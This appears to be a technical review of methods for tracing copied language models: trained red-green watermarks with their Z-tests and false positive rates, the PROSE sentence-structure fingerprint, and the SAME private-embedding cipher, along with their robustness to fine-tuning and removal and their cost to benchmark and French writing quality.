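The square root is the standard deviation of the count, the typical size of its chance variation. The correction $\beta$ is usually close to 1. On unmarked text, $Z$ roughly follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it exceeds 3.09 with probability of about 0.001. For a false positive rate of 0.001, the owner therefore declares a match when $Z$ is above 3.09.

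### Why each pair counts only once

The formula treats every pair of tokens as independent evidence, but repeats of the same pair are not independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack Obama". If the key happens to put "Obama" on the green list after "Barack", an article that uses the full name fifty times gains fifty green tokens from one chance assignment. They suggest counting each pair only the first time it appears. They add that this can make the test more sensitive, because repeated phrases tend to have low entropy.

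In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) measured how much repetition affects detection. They tested 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, using ten different keys per passage. The ordinary Z-test gave far more false positives than the theory predicts. One passage, which consisted largely of repeated line breaks, had a p-value of $10^{-21}$. They then counted each combination of context and token only once, and calculated p-values from exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. The false positive rates now matched the theory, apart from a slight excess at $k=0$, where every position shares one green list.

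Gloaguen and colleagues also remove repeated pairs but still use the normal approximation, which is less accurate for short texts. With $\gamma=0.25$ and 200 distinct pairs, a score above 3.09 requires at least 69 green pairs. The exact binomial probability of that is about 0.0017, while the normal approximation gives 0.001. With 50,000 pairs the error is negligible.

### The correction and the theorem behind the test

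The factor $\beta$ is needed because each green list has a fixed size. Suppose that three different words follow *maison* in the answers. If the first two are green, the third is slightly less likely to be green, because two places on the list have gone. The green count therefore varies a little less than it would if every pair had its own independent draw. Let $m_h$ be the number of different tokens that follow context $h$, and $|\mathcal V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Gloaguen and colleagues define an effective length and set $\beta$ from it:

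$$n_{\text{eff}}=\sum_h m_h\,\frac{|\mathcal V|-m_h}{|\mathcal V|-1},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}}.$$

A context with a single follower contributes exactly 1. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a context with 2,000 different followers contributes about 1,969, so even very common words hardly change the result. The correction would matter at $k=0$, where a text that used a quarter of the vocabulary would have a $\beta$ of about 0.87. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave $\beta$ out, which makes their test slightly more cautious, because $\beta$ is at most 1 and dividing by it can only raise a positive score.

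Gloaguen and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the distribution of $Z$ on unmarked text approaches the standard normal as the text gets longer. The theorem assumes that the text is independent of the key and that its contexts are varied enough for the largest $m_h$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$.

They expect natural text to have enough variety, but long French texts may not. With 100,000 distinct pairs, the square root is about 316, and a word as common as *de* could easily have more followers than that. The result still seems to hold. The number of green tokens among the followers of one context has a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. A sum of independent yes-or-no draws with unequal probabilities can have the same distribution, and such sums approach the normal curve whenever their variance grows large.

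Independence from the key is easier to violate in practice. If the owner uses the marked model to write the test questions, the questions will contain too many green pairs, and an unmarked chatbot that repeats phrases from them will seem to carry the mark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) deals with a similar problem in a test for models trained on watermarked text. The test skips any sequence of tokens that is already in the text the model is reading, because the model is likely to repeat it. The owner can do the same or write the questions by hand.

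The theorem also describes a fixed text tested with a randomly drawn key, whereas an owner draws one key and uses it on many models. All French text contains pairs such as *de la* and *il y*, so a key that happens to colour many of the common pairs green will raise the scores of many innocent models. The false positive rate is still 0.001 on average over all keys, but the false alarms may cluster on certain keys. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) also notes that removing repeats may not be enough, because language favours some sequences of tokens over others. The paper tests many keys on unmarked text and keeps one whose p-values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. An owner could do this too, if they choose the key before releasing the model.

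Some results in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) suggest that the check is worth making. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested three unmarked models on 1,000 general questions each and got p-values of 0.014, 0.039 and 0.89. None of these is a false alarm, but two values below 0.04 in three tests would occur by chance only about once in 230 attempts. Still, three tests are too few to show that anything was wrong with the key.

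### What pooling adds

The table shows how many green pairs the owner needs for a match at $\gamma=0.25$ and a false positive rate of 0.001, taking $\beta$ as 1.

| Distinct pairs | Green pairs expected by chance | Green pairs needed | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 69 | 34.5% |
| 50,000 | 12,500 | 12,800 | 25.6% |
| 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,599 | 25.3% |

In an unmarked text of 200 pairs, 28% or 30% can easily be green by chance. Over 50,000 pairs, these chance variations largely cancel out, so an excess of only 0.6 percentage points is enough to detect the watermark.

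Pooling can therefore recover a faint signal. If a copy's mark has faded until only 26% of its pairs are green, the average score from 200 pairs is 0.33, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 50,000 pairs, the average score is about 5.2, with a p-value near $10^{-7}$.

A weaker signal requires many more pairs, however. The average score is proportional to the excess and to the square root of the number of pairs, so if the excess is halved, the owner needs four times as many pairs to reach the same score. At an excess of one percentage point, the average score reaches 3.09 at about 18,000 pairs, but half of all tests with that many pairs would still score lower. To succeed nine times in ten, the owner needs about 36,000 pairs, or 3.6 million if the excess is a tenth of a point.

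There are always fewer distinct pairs than tokens, because each pair counts only once. A thousand answers of up to 200 tokens contain at most 200,000 tokens, and each further answer adds fewer new pairs as the common ones are used up. The loss is tolerable at this scale. If three quarters of the tokens were repeats, the share needed for a match would rise only from 25.3% to 25.6%. Asking a thousand nearly identical questions would yield far fewer distinct pairs, since the answers would share most of their phrases.

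### The standard run

In their main experiments, Gloaguen and colleagues send the suspect model 1,000 questions from a French version of the Alpaca instruction set and cut each answer off at 200 tokens. They estimate that one such test costs about $0.20, or $1 per million output tokens.

The test detected the mark in every run on marked versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that no one had yet modified. It never detected the mark in the unmarked originals.

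The owner needs to ask questions from the domain in which the model was marked. Gloaguen and colleagues marked a Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics and sent it 1,000 questions each on mathematics, programming, medicine and general subjects. On average over five runs, only the mathematics answers passed the detection threshold. Sun and colleagues found a less clear separation in a Qwen2.5-7B that they had marked in mathematics themselves. In the default setting, the test did not detect the mark in its answers to general questions, with a p-value of 0.027 against a limit of 0.001. The test did detect it when a system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning ($8\times10^{-5}$) and when the model ran with 4-bit weights ($1.3\times10^{-4}$). These detections would not lead to a false accusation, because the model was marked, but the mark had spread somewhat beyond mathematics.

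### How many questions the owner needs

The owner needs far fewer than a thousand questions to test most unmodified models. In the first version of their work, Gloaguen and colleagues used a much stricter false positive rate of 0.00001. They still detected the watermark within 10 questions for most combinations of model and domain, and within 200 for all of them.

Mathematics needs the most text because of its low entropy. In a published example, the marked 1-billion-parameter Llama was asked in French for a popular song and details of its artist, and its answer had a p-value of $2\times10^{-11}$, which would be enough evidence on its own. Its answer to a school problem about a ship's travel time had a p-value of only 0.007, so the owner would need more answers.

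The detection rates for single answers give a rough idea of the number of questions each setting requires. A Qwen2.5-3B marked in mathematics passed a 1% false positive threshold, a score of 2.33, in 12% of its answers. If scores scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1, that average must be about 1.15. For a pooled score to exceed 3.09 nine times in ten, its average has to be about 4.37. The average grows with the square root of the number of answers, so the owner needs about $(4.37/1.15)^2$, or 15 answers. The same calculation for other settings gives these estimates:

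| Model and domain | Context $k$ | Strength $\delta$ | Single answers detected at 1% | Estimated answers for a pooled match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, French | 1 | 4 | 89% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, health | 1 | 4 | 79% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 1 | 4 | 12% | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, French | 1 | 4 | 98% | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, French | 1 | 2 | 63% | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, French | 2 | 2 | 14% | 13 |

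These figures are optimistic, because they assume that every answer adds as many new pairs as the one before and carries an equally strong signal, although some questions allow much more freedom in the answer than others. Still, they show why a lower strength need not prevent detection. On the French Llama, the owner can make up for a reduction of $\delta$ from 4 to 2 with a couple of extra questions. In every combination of strength and context length that Gloaguen and colleagues tested on this model, the average p-value fell below 0.00001 within 1,000 questions. An owner who expects nobody to alter the model could therefore use a weaker mark. Asking more questions than an unaltered model requires provides a margin against changes such as fine-tuning, which can weaken the signal far more than a lower $\delta$ does.

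Sun and colleagues had less success when they trained this type of watermark themselves. They chose mathematics as the domain and followed the same protocol, with 1,000 questions and a p-value limit of 0.001. They first trained three models on 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 general instructions, and only a Qwen2.5-3B passed the test. The p-values for a Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama-3.2-3B were 0.22 and 0.002. When they switched to the mathematics collection that Gloaguen and colleagues had used, all three passed, with p-values of $1.7\times10^{-7}$, $2.4\times10^{-19}$ and 0.00048.

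Their training was lighter than the original recipe. They trained LoRA adapters rather than all the weights, used much smaller batches, and in the second attempt used only 1,000 different examples. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily an owner can embed a weak mark than of the method's limits. They also show why an owner should run the full test on their own model before releasing it, when fixing a failure takes only another round of training.

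### What a success rate over five runs can show

Gloaguen and colleagues report most of their results as a fingerprint success rate, the share of independent verification runs in which the test finds the mark. Each run is a complete pooled test with its own set of answers. They average over five runs, so the rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

Five runs are enough to distinguish a mark that the owner can nearly always detect from one that has disappeared, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If all five succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 55% at a one-sided confidence level of 95%, because a test that works 55% of the time succeeds five times in a row about once in twenty attempts. If all five fail, the true rate could be as high as 45%. If four succeed, the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%. A difference between 0.8 and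 1 in a table of results may therefore be due to chance.

The lack of detections in unmarked models is even weaker evidence. Five runs without a detection cannot confirm a false positive rate of 0.001, since a rate of 45% could give the same result. Sun and colleagues allow for this uncertainty with their own, different fingerprint: after finding no false positives in 100 answers from an unmarked model, they assume a rate of up to 2.95% per answer instead of zero. To establish a rate below 0.001 by experiment alone, an owner would need about 3,000 runs without a false positive. Confidence in the rate therefore has to come mainly from the theorem and from large tests like the one by Fernandez and colleagues.

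A success rate also doesn't show how narrowly a model passed, so the p-values are more informative here. The Llama-3.2-3B with a p-value of 0.00048 and the Qwen2.5-7B with $2.4\times10^{-19}$ each count as one success. The Llama's score was about 3.3, only slightly above the threshold of 3.09. If 3.3 is its true average and repeated runs vary as much as the test assumes, the model would fail about four times in ten.

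Repeated runs on one marked model measure only how much its answers vary, not how often training again with another key or base model would produce a mark too weak to detect. In Sun and colleagues' first attempt, two of the three models had marks too weak to detect.

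## Marks carried by sentence structure or a private vocabulary

A red-green watermark depends on the exact words of an answer. Rewriting the answer replaces many of its favoured token pairs with pairs of random colour, which weakens the evidence even if the meaning stays the same. Two designs from 2026 also aim to trace a model, but carry the signal differently. PROSE, the fingerprint that Sun and colleagues propose, trains a model to end its answers in one domain with sentences of a certain structure. SAME trains a model to understand questions written in a secret code.

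### Writing a sentence as a graph

PROSE relies on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that records a sentence's meaning as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. Opitz, Parcalabescu and Frank (2020), in *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles*, use the sentence "A cat drinks water" as an example. Its graph amounts to five statements, called triples:

- $x_1$ is an instance of *drink-01* (the number picks out one sense of the verb).
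- $x_2$ is an instance of *cat*.
- $x_3$ is an instance of *water*.
- The ARG0 of $x_1$, here the drinker, is $x_2$.
- The ARG1 of $x_1$, here the thing drunk, is $x_3$.

"Water is drunk by a cat" has the same graph, because AMR ignores word order and the choice between active and passive.

Sun and colleagues also remove the particular words. Their program replaces each verb with V, each common noun with N and each number with NUM, and renames the variables in a fixed order. The cat sentence and "A child reads a book" both become a V with one N as its ARG0 and another as its ARG1. That structure would be useless as a mark because so many ordinary sentences share it. The PROSE templates are more specific. One for mathematics links a calculation, its result and a number, as in "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added".

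The owner also needs to measure how closely a sentence fits a template. The standard method, Smatch, pairs up the variables of two graphs so that as many triples as possible agree, then calculates an F1 score from the share of each graph's triples that match. "A cat drinks water" and "A cat drinks milk" share four of their five triples, so they score 0.8. Opitz and colleagues point out that Smatch penalises a near-synonym as heavily as an unrelated word. Their variant, S2match, gives partial credit when two concepts have similar word vectors. If *water* and *milk* had a similarity of 0.7, the score would rise to 4.7 out of 5, or 0.94.

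PROSE uses S2match with a threshold of 0.75. Two graphs of five triples each meet the threshold with one complete mismatch (0.8) but not with two (0.6). S2match's partial credit probably matters less here than in its original uses, because placeholders have already replaced most of the words.

### Training the model to use the templates

The idea of marking text with private AMR templates comes from SWAN, a content watermark. Sun and colleagues adapt it to models in four steps:

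1. The owner writes a private bank of templates for the closing sentences of answers in one domain. The banks for mathematics and medicine each contain four structures, with ten example sentences per structure.
2. For each training question, the owner picks a template and asks a stronger model, the teacher, to write a full answer that ends with a sentence of that structure. The teacher in the experiments was DeepSeek-v4-pro.
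3. A program parses the last sentence, inserts the placeholders and compares the result with the template. It keeps the answer only if the S2match score is at least 0.75.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model on 500 of these answers mixed with 500 ordinary instruction examples.

The filter is needed because the teacher often fails to produce the requested structure, and training on those failures would blur the pattern. The ordinary examples keep the model from ending answers on every subject this way. They serve the same purpose as the second loss in Gloaguen and colleagues' method, but PROSE needs only standard fine-tuning on finished text. The model also picks up the teacher's reasoning along with the mark, which complicates any comparison of its quality before and after fine-tuning.

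Training takes little compute. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on two consumer graphics cards, making five passes over the 1,000 examples. With at most 1,536 tokens per example, that is no more than 7.7 million tokens, less than a tenth of what the French watermark took. But the owner has to design a new template bank for every domain, and a poor one may be hard for the model to learn or may match the output of unmarked models by accident.

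### How many matches are enough

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it 100 questions from the domain, none of which were used in training. A program extracts and parses the last sentence of each answer. An automated judge then receives the sentence, the templates, a written description of each template and the structural scores, and decides whether the sentence preserves the main relations of any template. It can answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and only "yes" counts as a match. The judge is more lenient than the training filter because the parser makes mistakes and a model may express a structure in unforeseen wording.

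Let $S$ be the number of matches in $M$ answers, and suppose that an unmarked model matches with probability at most $p_0$ on each question. The expected number of chance matches is then at most $Mp_0$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent yes-or-no results is likely to exceed its expected value. For any $t>0$,

$$\Pr(S \ge Mp_0+t)\le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{M}\right).$$

The owner wants the right-hand side to be no larger than the chosen false positive rate $\alpha$. Taking logarithms gives $t\ge\sqrt{\tfrac{M}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\alpha}}$, so the threshold is

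$$\tau=\left\lceil Mp_0+\sqrt{\frac{M}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}\,\right\rceil.$$

With $M=100$, $p_0=0.0295$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the first term is 2.95 and the second is 18.58. The sum is 21.53, which rounds up to 22. Sun and colleagues state the rule as more than 22 matches in their main text and as at least 22 in their appendix. None of their results for PROSE is close enough to the threshold for this difference to matter.

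Most of the threshold comes from the second term. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare chance matches are, so it leaves a wide margin. An exact binomial calculation with the same $p_0$ and $\alpha$ would require only 10 matches.

Sun and colleagues marked three models separately for mathematics, using school problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and for medicine, using exam questions from MedQA. The table gives the number of matches in 100 answers.

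| Model | GSM8K, unmarked | GSM8K, marked | MedQA, unmarked | MedQA, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 98 | 7 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 100 | 10 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 96 | 6 | 94 |

A single answer therefore gives much more evidence about the model than it usually does with a red-green mark in mathematics. If the owner asked only ten questions, the formula would require seven matches, and a model that matches 96% of the time would almost always reach seven.

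The mark also stayed within its domain. The Qwen2.5-3B marked for mathematics produced no matches on 100 questions from each of five other benchmarks, which cover science, general knowledge, common sense, common misconceptions and biomedical research. This was a fairly easy test, because a template about a calculation and its numerical result is unlikely to fit answers on most of these subjects. General instructions were a harder test when a system prompt told the models to reason step by step and finish with a concise sentence. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen then matched on 3 answers out of 100 and the 7-billion-parameter one on 8, still far too few for a detection.

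### A chance rate measured on other models

The red-green test requires no control models, because its chance rate follows from the random key. PROSE involves no comparable random draw. The owner selects structures that sound natural in the domain, and only experiments can show how often unmarked models use them too. Sun and colleagues derived their bound from the three unmarked models that never matched on GSM8K. It is the highest rate at which 100 answers would contain no match with a probability of 5%:

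$$(1-p_0)^{100}=0.05,\qquad p_0\approx0.0295.$$

This bound applies to those three models on that kind of question. Another developer might independently train a model to finish every solution with "the result comes to" and a number. Such a model could match most of the time and look like a copy.

The concern is practical in medicine, where unmarked models matched on 6% to 10% of MedQA questions, so a bound of 0.0295 is too low. The same method, applied to the highest of these counts, gives an upper bound of about 0.164 and a threshold of 35 matches, which the marked models pass easily. An unmarked model that matched at a rate of 0.164 would reach the mathematical threshold of 22 matches in about 9% of tests, so an owner who used that threshold for medicine could not rely on a false positive rate of 0.001.

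Asking more questions can make up for a faint red-green mark, but not for a low match rate in PROSE. As the number of questions grows, the share of matches that PROSE requires gets closer to the bound $p_0$ but doesn't fall below it. A copy that matched on only 2% of answers would go undetected however many questions the owner asked, unless the owner also tested more control answers and lowered the bound.

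The owner could reintroduce randomness by writing many equally natural template banks, picking one at random and keeping the others as controls, much as Li and colleagues do with marked documents. But the owner would need a thousand banks to reach a false positive rate of 0.001.

### A secret vector for every token

Unlike PROSE, which changes how a model writes, *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model can read. A language model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. For Qwen3-8B, the main test model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. *SAME* creates a second table of the same size, which gives every token a private vector that only the owner knows. The private vectors are filled at random. In the main experiments, each number is −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and the private vectors are on average about 19 times as long as the public ones. Encoding a question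 with this table keeps the tokens in order but replaces each with its secret counterpart, as in a substitution cipher.

The owner then trains the model to read the cipher. Every training question $x$ goes through the model twice, once with public embeddings $X_N(x)$ and once with private ones $X_P(x)$, and both versions have the same target answer $y$. The loss is the sum

$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_N(x)),y\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_P(x)),y\big),$$

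where $f_\theta$ is the model and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual fine-tuning loss, which falls as the target answer becomes more probable. The first term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour and the second teaches it the private table. The table itself never changes during training, and the owner does not release it.

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for ten passes over about 51,500 Alpaca examples. It learned to read new questions as well as those in the training data. When they used the private table to ask for a Python class that represents a book, the model wrote a correct one.

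They offer two ways to verify a model. In fixed verification, the owner adds 20 questions such as "What watermark does this model carry?" to the private half of the training data and teaches the model to answer with a special marker. The owner later asks the same questions in private form and counts the replies that contain the marker. This is a query-key fingerprint with questions that an ordinary user cannot type.

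In semantic verification, the owner writes new questions to suit whatever the suspect model does, encodes them with the private table, and checks whether the model answers sensibly, without comparing its responses to prepared answers. The questions can be film reviews for a model that classifies them, or programming tasks for a coding model. The encoding triggers the mark regardless of subject, so the mark is not confined to one domain.

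SAME's major restriction, which Song and colleagues state, is that verification requires access to the suspect model's input embeddings. An ordinary chatbot or API accepts only text and looks up the public embeddings itself, so the owner cannot send it private vectors. The owner therefore needs the weights or a host who cooperates. SAME could have helped with a model posted openly, like the leaked Mistral model, but not with one that a company runs behind a normal API. An owner who has the weights can also use methods such as HuRef and REEF, which don't require any training before release. The main comparison in *SAME* is with five methods that plant triggers and replies, so it doesn't show whether the private table does better than those alternatives.

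### What survives of the private table

Song and colleagues fine-tuned the marked Qwen3-8B separately on nine datasets, using only ordinary text. Fixed verification succeeded every time on all nine. Detection rates for the five other methods ranged from about 11% to 100%.

Semantic verification gave more mixed results. The table compares scores for ordinary and private input after fine-tuning. The score is the percentage of correct answers for the first four tasks and BERTScore for the others. BERTScore uses another language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning.

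| Task | Ordinary input | Private input | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.1 | 68.2 | 50 |
| AG News (topic) | 95.3 | 62.9 | 25 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 88.9 | 56.2 | 50 |
| MMLU (four options) | 72.9 | 28.0 | 25 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 91.0 | 89.8 | – |
| Dolly (instructions) | 89.0 | 85.6 | – |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 92.1 | 88.6 | – |
| Math | 88.3 | 81.6 | – |

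On BoolQ and MMLU, the model scored little better than chance with the private table. A weak score can still be informative, because an unmarked model may fail to give any valid answer. Song and colleagues gave the private table to an unmarked Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on SST-2, and it got 0% right.

The BERTScores overstate the quality of the answers, because even poor answers score high. In another test, Song and colleagues altered some of the numbers in every private vector. The average score was about 88 with the intact table and 82.7 after they changed 200 of the 4,096 positions. With that many changes, the model answered a request for a poem about a sunset by repeating that violets are blue. The Math score of 81.6 is therefore weak evidence that the model understood the questions, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Semantic verification also comes with no threshold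 or false positive rate, so the owner has to judge what counts as a match.

The results for ordinary input don't show clearly how much the mark lowers performance. The marked model scored 95.3% on AG News and the original scored 82.2%, probably because of the fine-tuning rather than the mark.

The private table also remained usable through longer training. Song and colleagues fine-tuned one marked model on BoolQ, SST-2, Dolly and AG News in turn and saw no substantial cumulative loss in its private answers. Training on human preferences about safe replies also had little effect. The researchers attribute this to the model converting ordinary and private text into similar internal representations, especially in its later layers, so that fine-tuning on ordinary text also changes how the model processes private text. The representations stayed similar throughout fine-tuning on the two datasets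 where they measured this.

Attempts to remove the mark showed the same connection between ordinary and private answers. MEraser first trains the model on mismatched questions and answers, then repairs it with correct ones. Both kinds of answer got worse in the first phase and recovered together in the second. BEEAR, which disturbs the model's internal activations, left both fairly stable. Training the model on public embeddings altered to increase its errors lowered the quality of both. In one published example from that test, the model answered a private question about iPhones and Android phones with "The sum of the two numbers is 10."

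These removal tests measured answer quality, not the fixed detection rate, so they don't show whether an owner could still have identified the model. The removal methods also had no access to the private table. Song and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could design a method against SAME that destroys the private path and spares the ordinary one.

SAME does not appear to survive distillation. Song and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on the marked model's ordinary answers. In a published example, this student model responded to private input by repeating a single line of code. The ordinary answers contained no trace of the cipher, so the student had never seen it. PROSE puts its mark into the answers, so students trained on enough of them can inherit it.

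## What the mark costs in task quality

A watermark that changes a model's choice of words can cause the model to get more tasks wrong, make its answers read worse even when they are right, and reduce how much it gains from later fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues measured all three effects. Accuracy hardly changed in most of their tests, but the marked models wrote clearly worse French.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

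Three chat models were marked in French, and each was tested on eight benchmarks with and without the mark. Seven of the benchmarks are in English and cover school science (ARC), general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), biomedical research (PubMedQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The eighth, FrenchBench, is in French. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after marking.

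| Model | FrenchBench | HumanEval | GSM8K | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.48 → 0.45 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

On the five benchmarks left out of the table, no score fell by more than 0.01.

The largest loss is in the smallest model's HumanEval score. The drop amounts to about ten of the benchmark's 164 problems, and two equally able models could easily differ by that much. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute it to small models' sensitivity to any further training and consider it independent of their method. That distinction makes little difference to the owner, since the extra training happens only to embed the mark.

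The averages are a poor measure of quality in the marked domain, because only one benchmark in eight is in French. The problem is clearer in a Qwen2.5-3B that Gloaguen and colleagues marked in mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 0.61 to 0.56, while its average stayed at 0.58. They see no significant drop, but GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and if they used all of them, a gap of 0.05 is about two and a half times the typical chance variation. One such gap among two dozen comparisons isn't conclusive, but chance is a less plausible explanation because the gap occurs in the domain where the mark should do the most harm.

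Watermarks in a different kind of language model show a similar pattern. *DenMark* (2026) compares five of them on LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from blanked-out text and fills it in over several passes. The unmarked model solved 57.6% of GSM8K problems, and the marked versions solved between 51.4% and 53.2%. The paper's own watermark lowered the MMLU score by 0.3 percentage points and the GSM8K score by nearly six. A mathematical solution is a chain of steps, so one wrong token can make the later steps wrong too.

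Results look better for medicine in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, where the unmarked model scored 0.70 on PubMedQA and the marked one scored 0.69. This comparison is weaker than it seems because they marked the version of Qwen that only continues text, while the unmarked scores they list match those of the chat version.

### How the answers read

To measure writing quality, Gloaguen and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from every model to each of three sets of instructions: general, mathematical and French. GPT-5-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10.

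| Model | General | Mathematics | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.78 → 5.52 | 6.45 → 6.23 | 5.10 → 3.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.62 → 6.52 | 7.46 → 7.54 | 6.47 → 5.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.86 → 6.64 | 8.51 → 8.48 | 6.90 → 4.82 |

The French scores fell by 1.35 to 2.08 points. After marking, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored lower in French than the unmarked 1-billion-parameter one. The drop is too large and consistent to dismiss, although the scores come from a single automated judge and no French readers checked them.

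The published examples show what the judge probably disliked. Asked to define "hypocrite", the marked Qwen wrote "Cette termes appelle souvent a voir", pairing a feminine singular "this" with a masculine plural noun. The missing accent comes from the paper's formatting. The marked 8-billion-parameter Llama introduced some quotations "sur la theme de l'amitie", where the unmarked model had correctly written "sur le theme". After *sur*, the key may have put *la* on the green list and *le* on the red list. The unmarked models made mistakes too. The unmarked 1-billion-parameter Llama advised a user with a leaking tap to "couper l'echelle", or cut the ladder.

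Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage because the model doesn't have to write anything. The testing software usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers and picks the highest. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, and only the wrong one is green. With $\delta=4$, the wrong answer rises to about 0.36, which is still below the right answer, so the benchmark score doesn't change. But if the model draws its next word from those same probabilities, it picks the wrong one more than a third of the time. A 200-token answer requires 200 draws, so even an error rate of one in a hundred would produce two errors on average.

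Multiple-choice tests are even less informative for a watermark applied by the sampling software, because the model's own probabilities don't change. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, therefore uses only free-form writing tasks. It finds no significant loss overall and smaller differences in larger models, but warns that watermarks may introduce factual errors that perplexity and similarity scores don't capture well. *OpenStamp* (2026), which presents a watermark for open-weight models, reports accuracy on ARC, BoolQ and HellaSwag that is statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's. All three benchmarks use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so the result doesn't show how well the marked model writes.

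Perplexity isn't a reliable substitute either. Gloaguen and colleagues call its increase for French minimal, from 1.45 to 1.75 for the largest model. Some values in the table are below 1, which is impossible for perplexity, so the figures are presumably natural logarithms. In that case, perplexity rose by 35%, from about 4.3 to 5.8. For Qwen it rose by only about 6%, yet the judge's score dropped by 1.35 points.

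### Learning from later fine-tuning

Many people download open-weight models to train them further, so a mark that made this harder would also make the model less useful to honest users. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-3B they had marked in French, and an unmarked copy, on French conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. In a separate test outside the marked domain, they fine-tuned both on instructions in Galician, a language of north-western Spain. The table gives benchmark accuracy in per cent.

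| Model | FrenchBench, before → after | GalicianBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 59 → 63 | 46 → 50 |
| Marked in French | 57 → 59 | 46 → 51 |

In Galician, the mark made no visible difference. In French, the marked model started two points behind the unmarked one. After French training, the marked model had gained two points and the unmarked one four, so the gap grew to four points.

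Because both models improved, Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the mark does not hinder later fine-tuning. The Galician result supports them, but the French result fits a modest hindrance at least as well as none. Part of the new training may have gone into undoing the bias towards green words before it could improve anything else. But the scores come from a single pair of models, and differences of two points could be partly noise.

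### Strength and the loss outside the domain

The owner can reduce the damage within the domain by lowering the strength $\delta$, but then needs more questions to test a suspect model. Gloaguen and colleagues varied $\delta$ on the French-marked Qwen. FrenchBench accuracy was 0.61 at $\delta=0.5$ and 0.57 at the highest strength, and they could detect every version within 1,000 questions.

The unmarked model scored 0.59, two points below the weakly marked one. A weak mark should not make a model better at French, so that gain is probably chance, and the two points lost at full strength may be chance as well. FrenchBench seems too coarse to guide the choice of $\delta$. The judge's scores showed the harm most clearly and would be more useful, but Gloaguen and colleagues report them only for $\delta=4$, giving perplexity and benchmark accuracy for lower strengths. Their advice to lower $\delta$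 when quality matters is plausible, but they haven't shown how many points of reading quality it would recover.

They chose $\delta=4$ because they considered easy detection worth the small loss in accuracy. An owner who expects many French-speaking customers could reasonably choose a lower value, since a pooled test can make up for a weaker mark with extra questions that cost cents, while customers would see the worse answers from a stronger mark every day.

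The second control is the loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on general text. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained the French mark into Qwen without this loss, average accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.57. Compared with the normally marked model, MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K each fell by 0.01, TruthfulQA fell by 0.02, and FrenchBench stayed at 0.57. They call the loss critical for preserving utility, but a one-point difference is too small to justify that word. The loss does nothing for French readers, but the owner gives up little by including it, and it also helps to hide the mark from anyone who tests the model outside the domain.

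### The cost of PROSE

PROSE marks the structure of a closing sentence, so it should disturb the rest of the answer less than a watermark that biases every word. Sun and colleagues tested two marked versions of Qwen2.5-3B on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unmarked | PROSE for mathematics | PROSE for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| MMLU | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HellaSwag | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
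| TruthfulQA | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| PubMedQA | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

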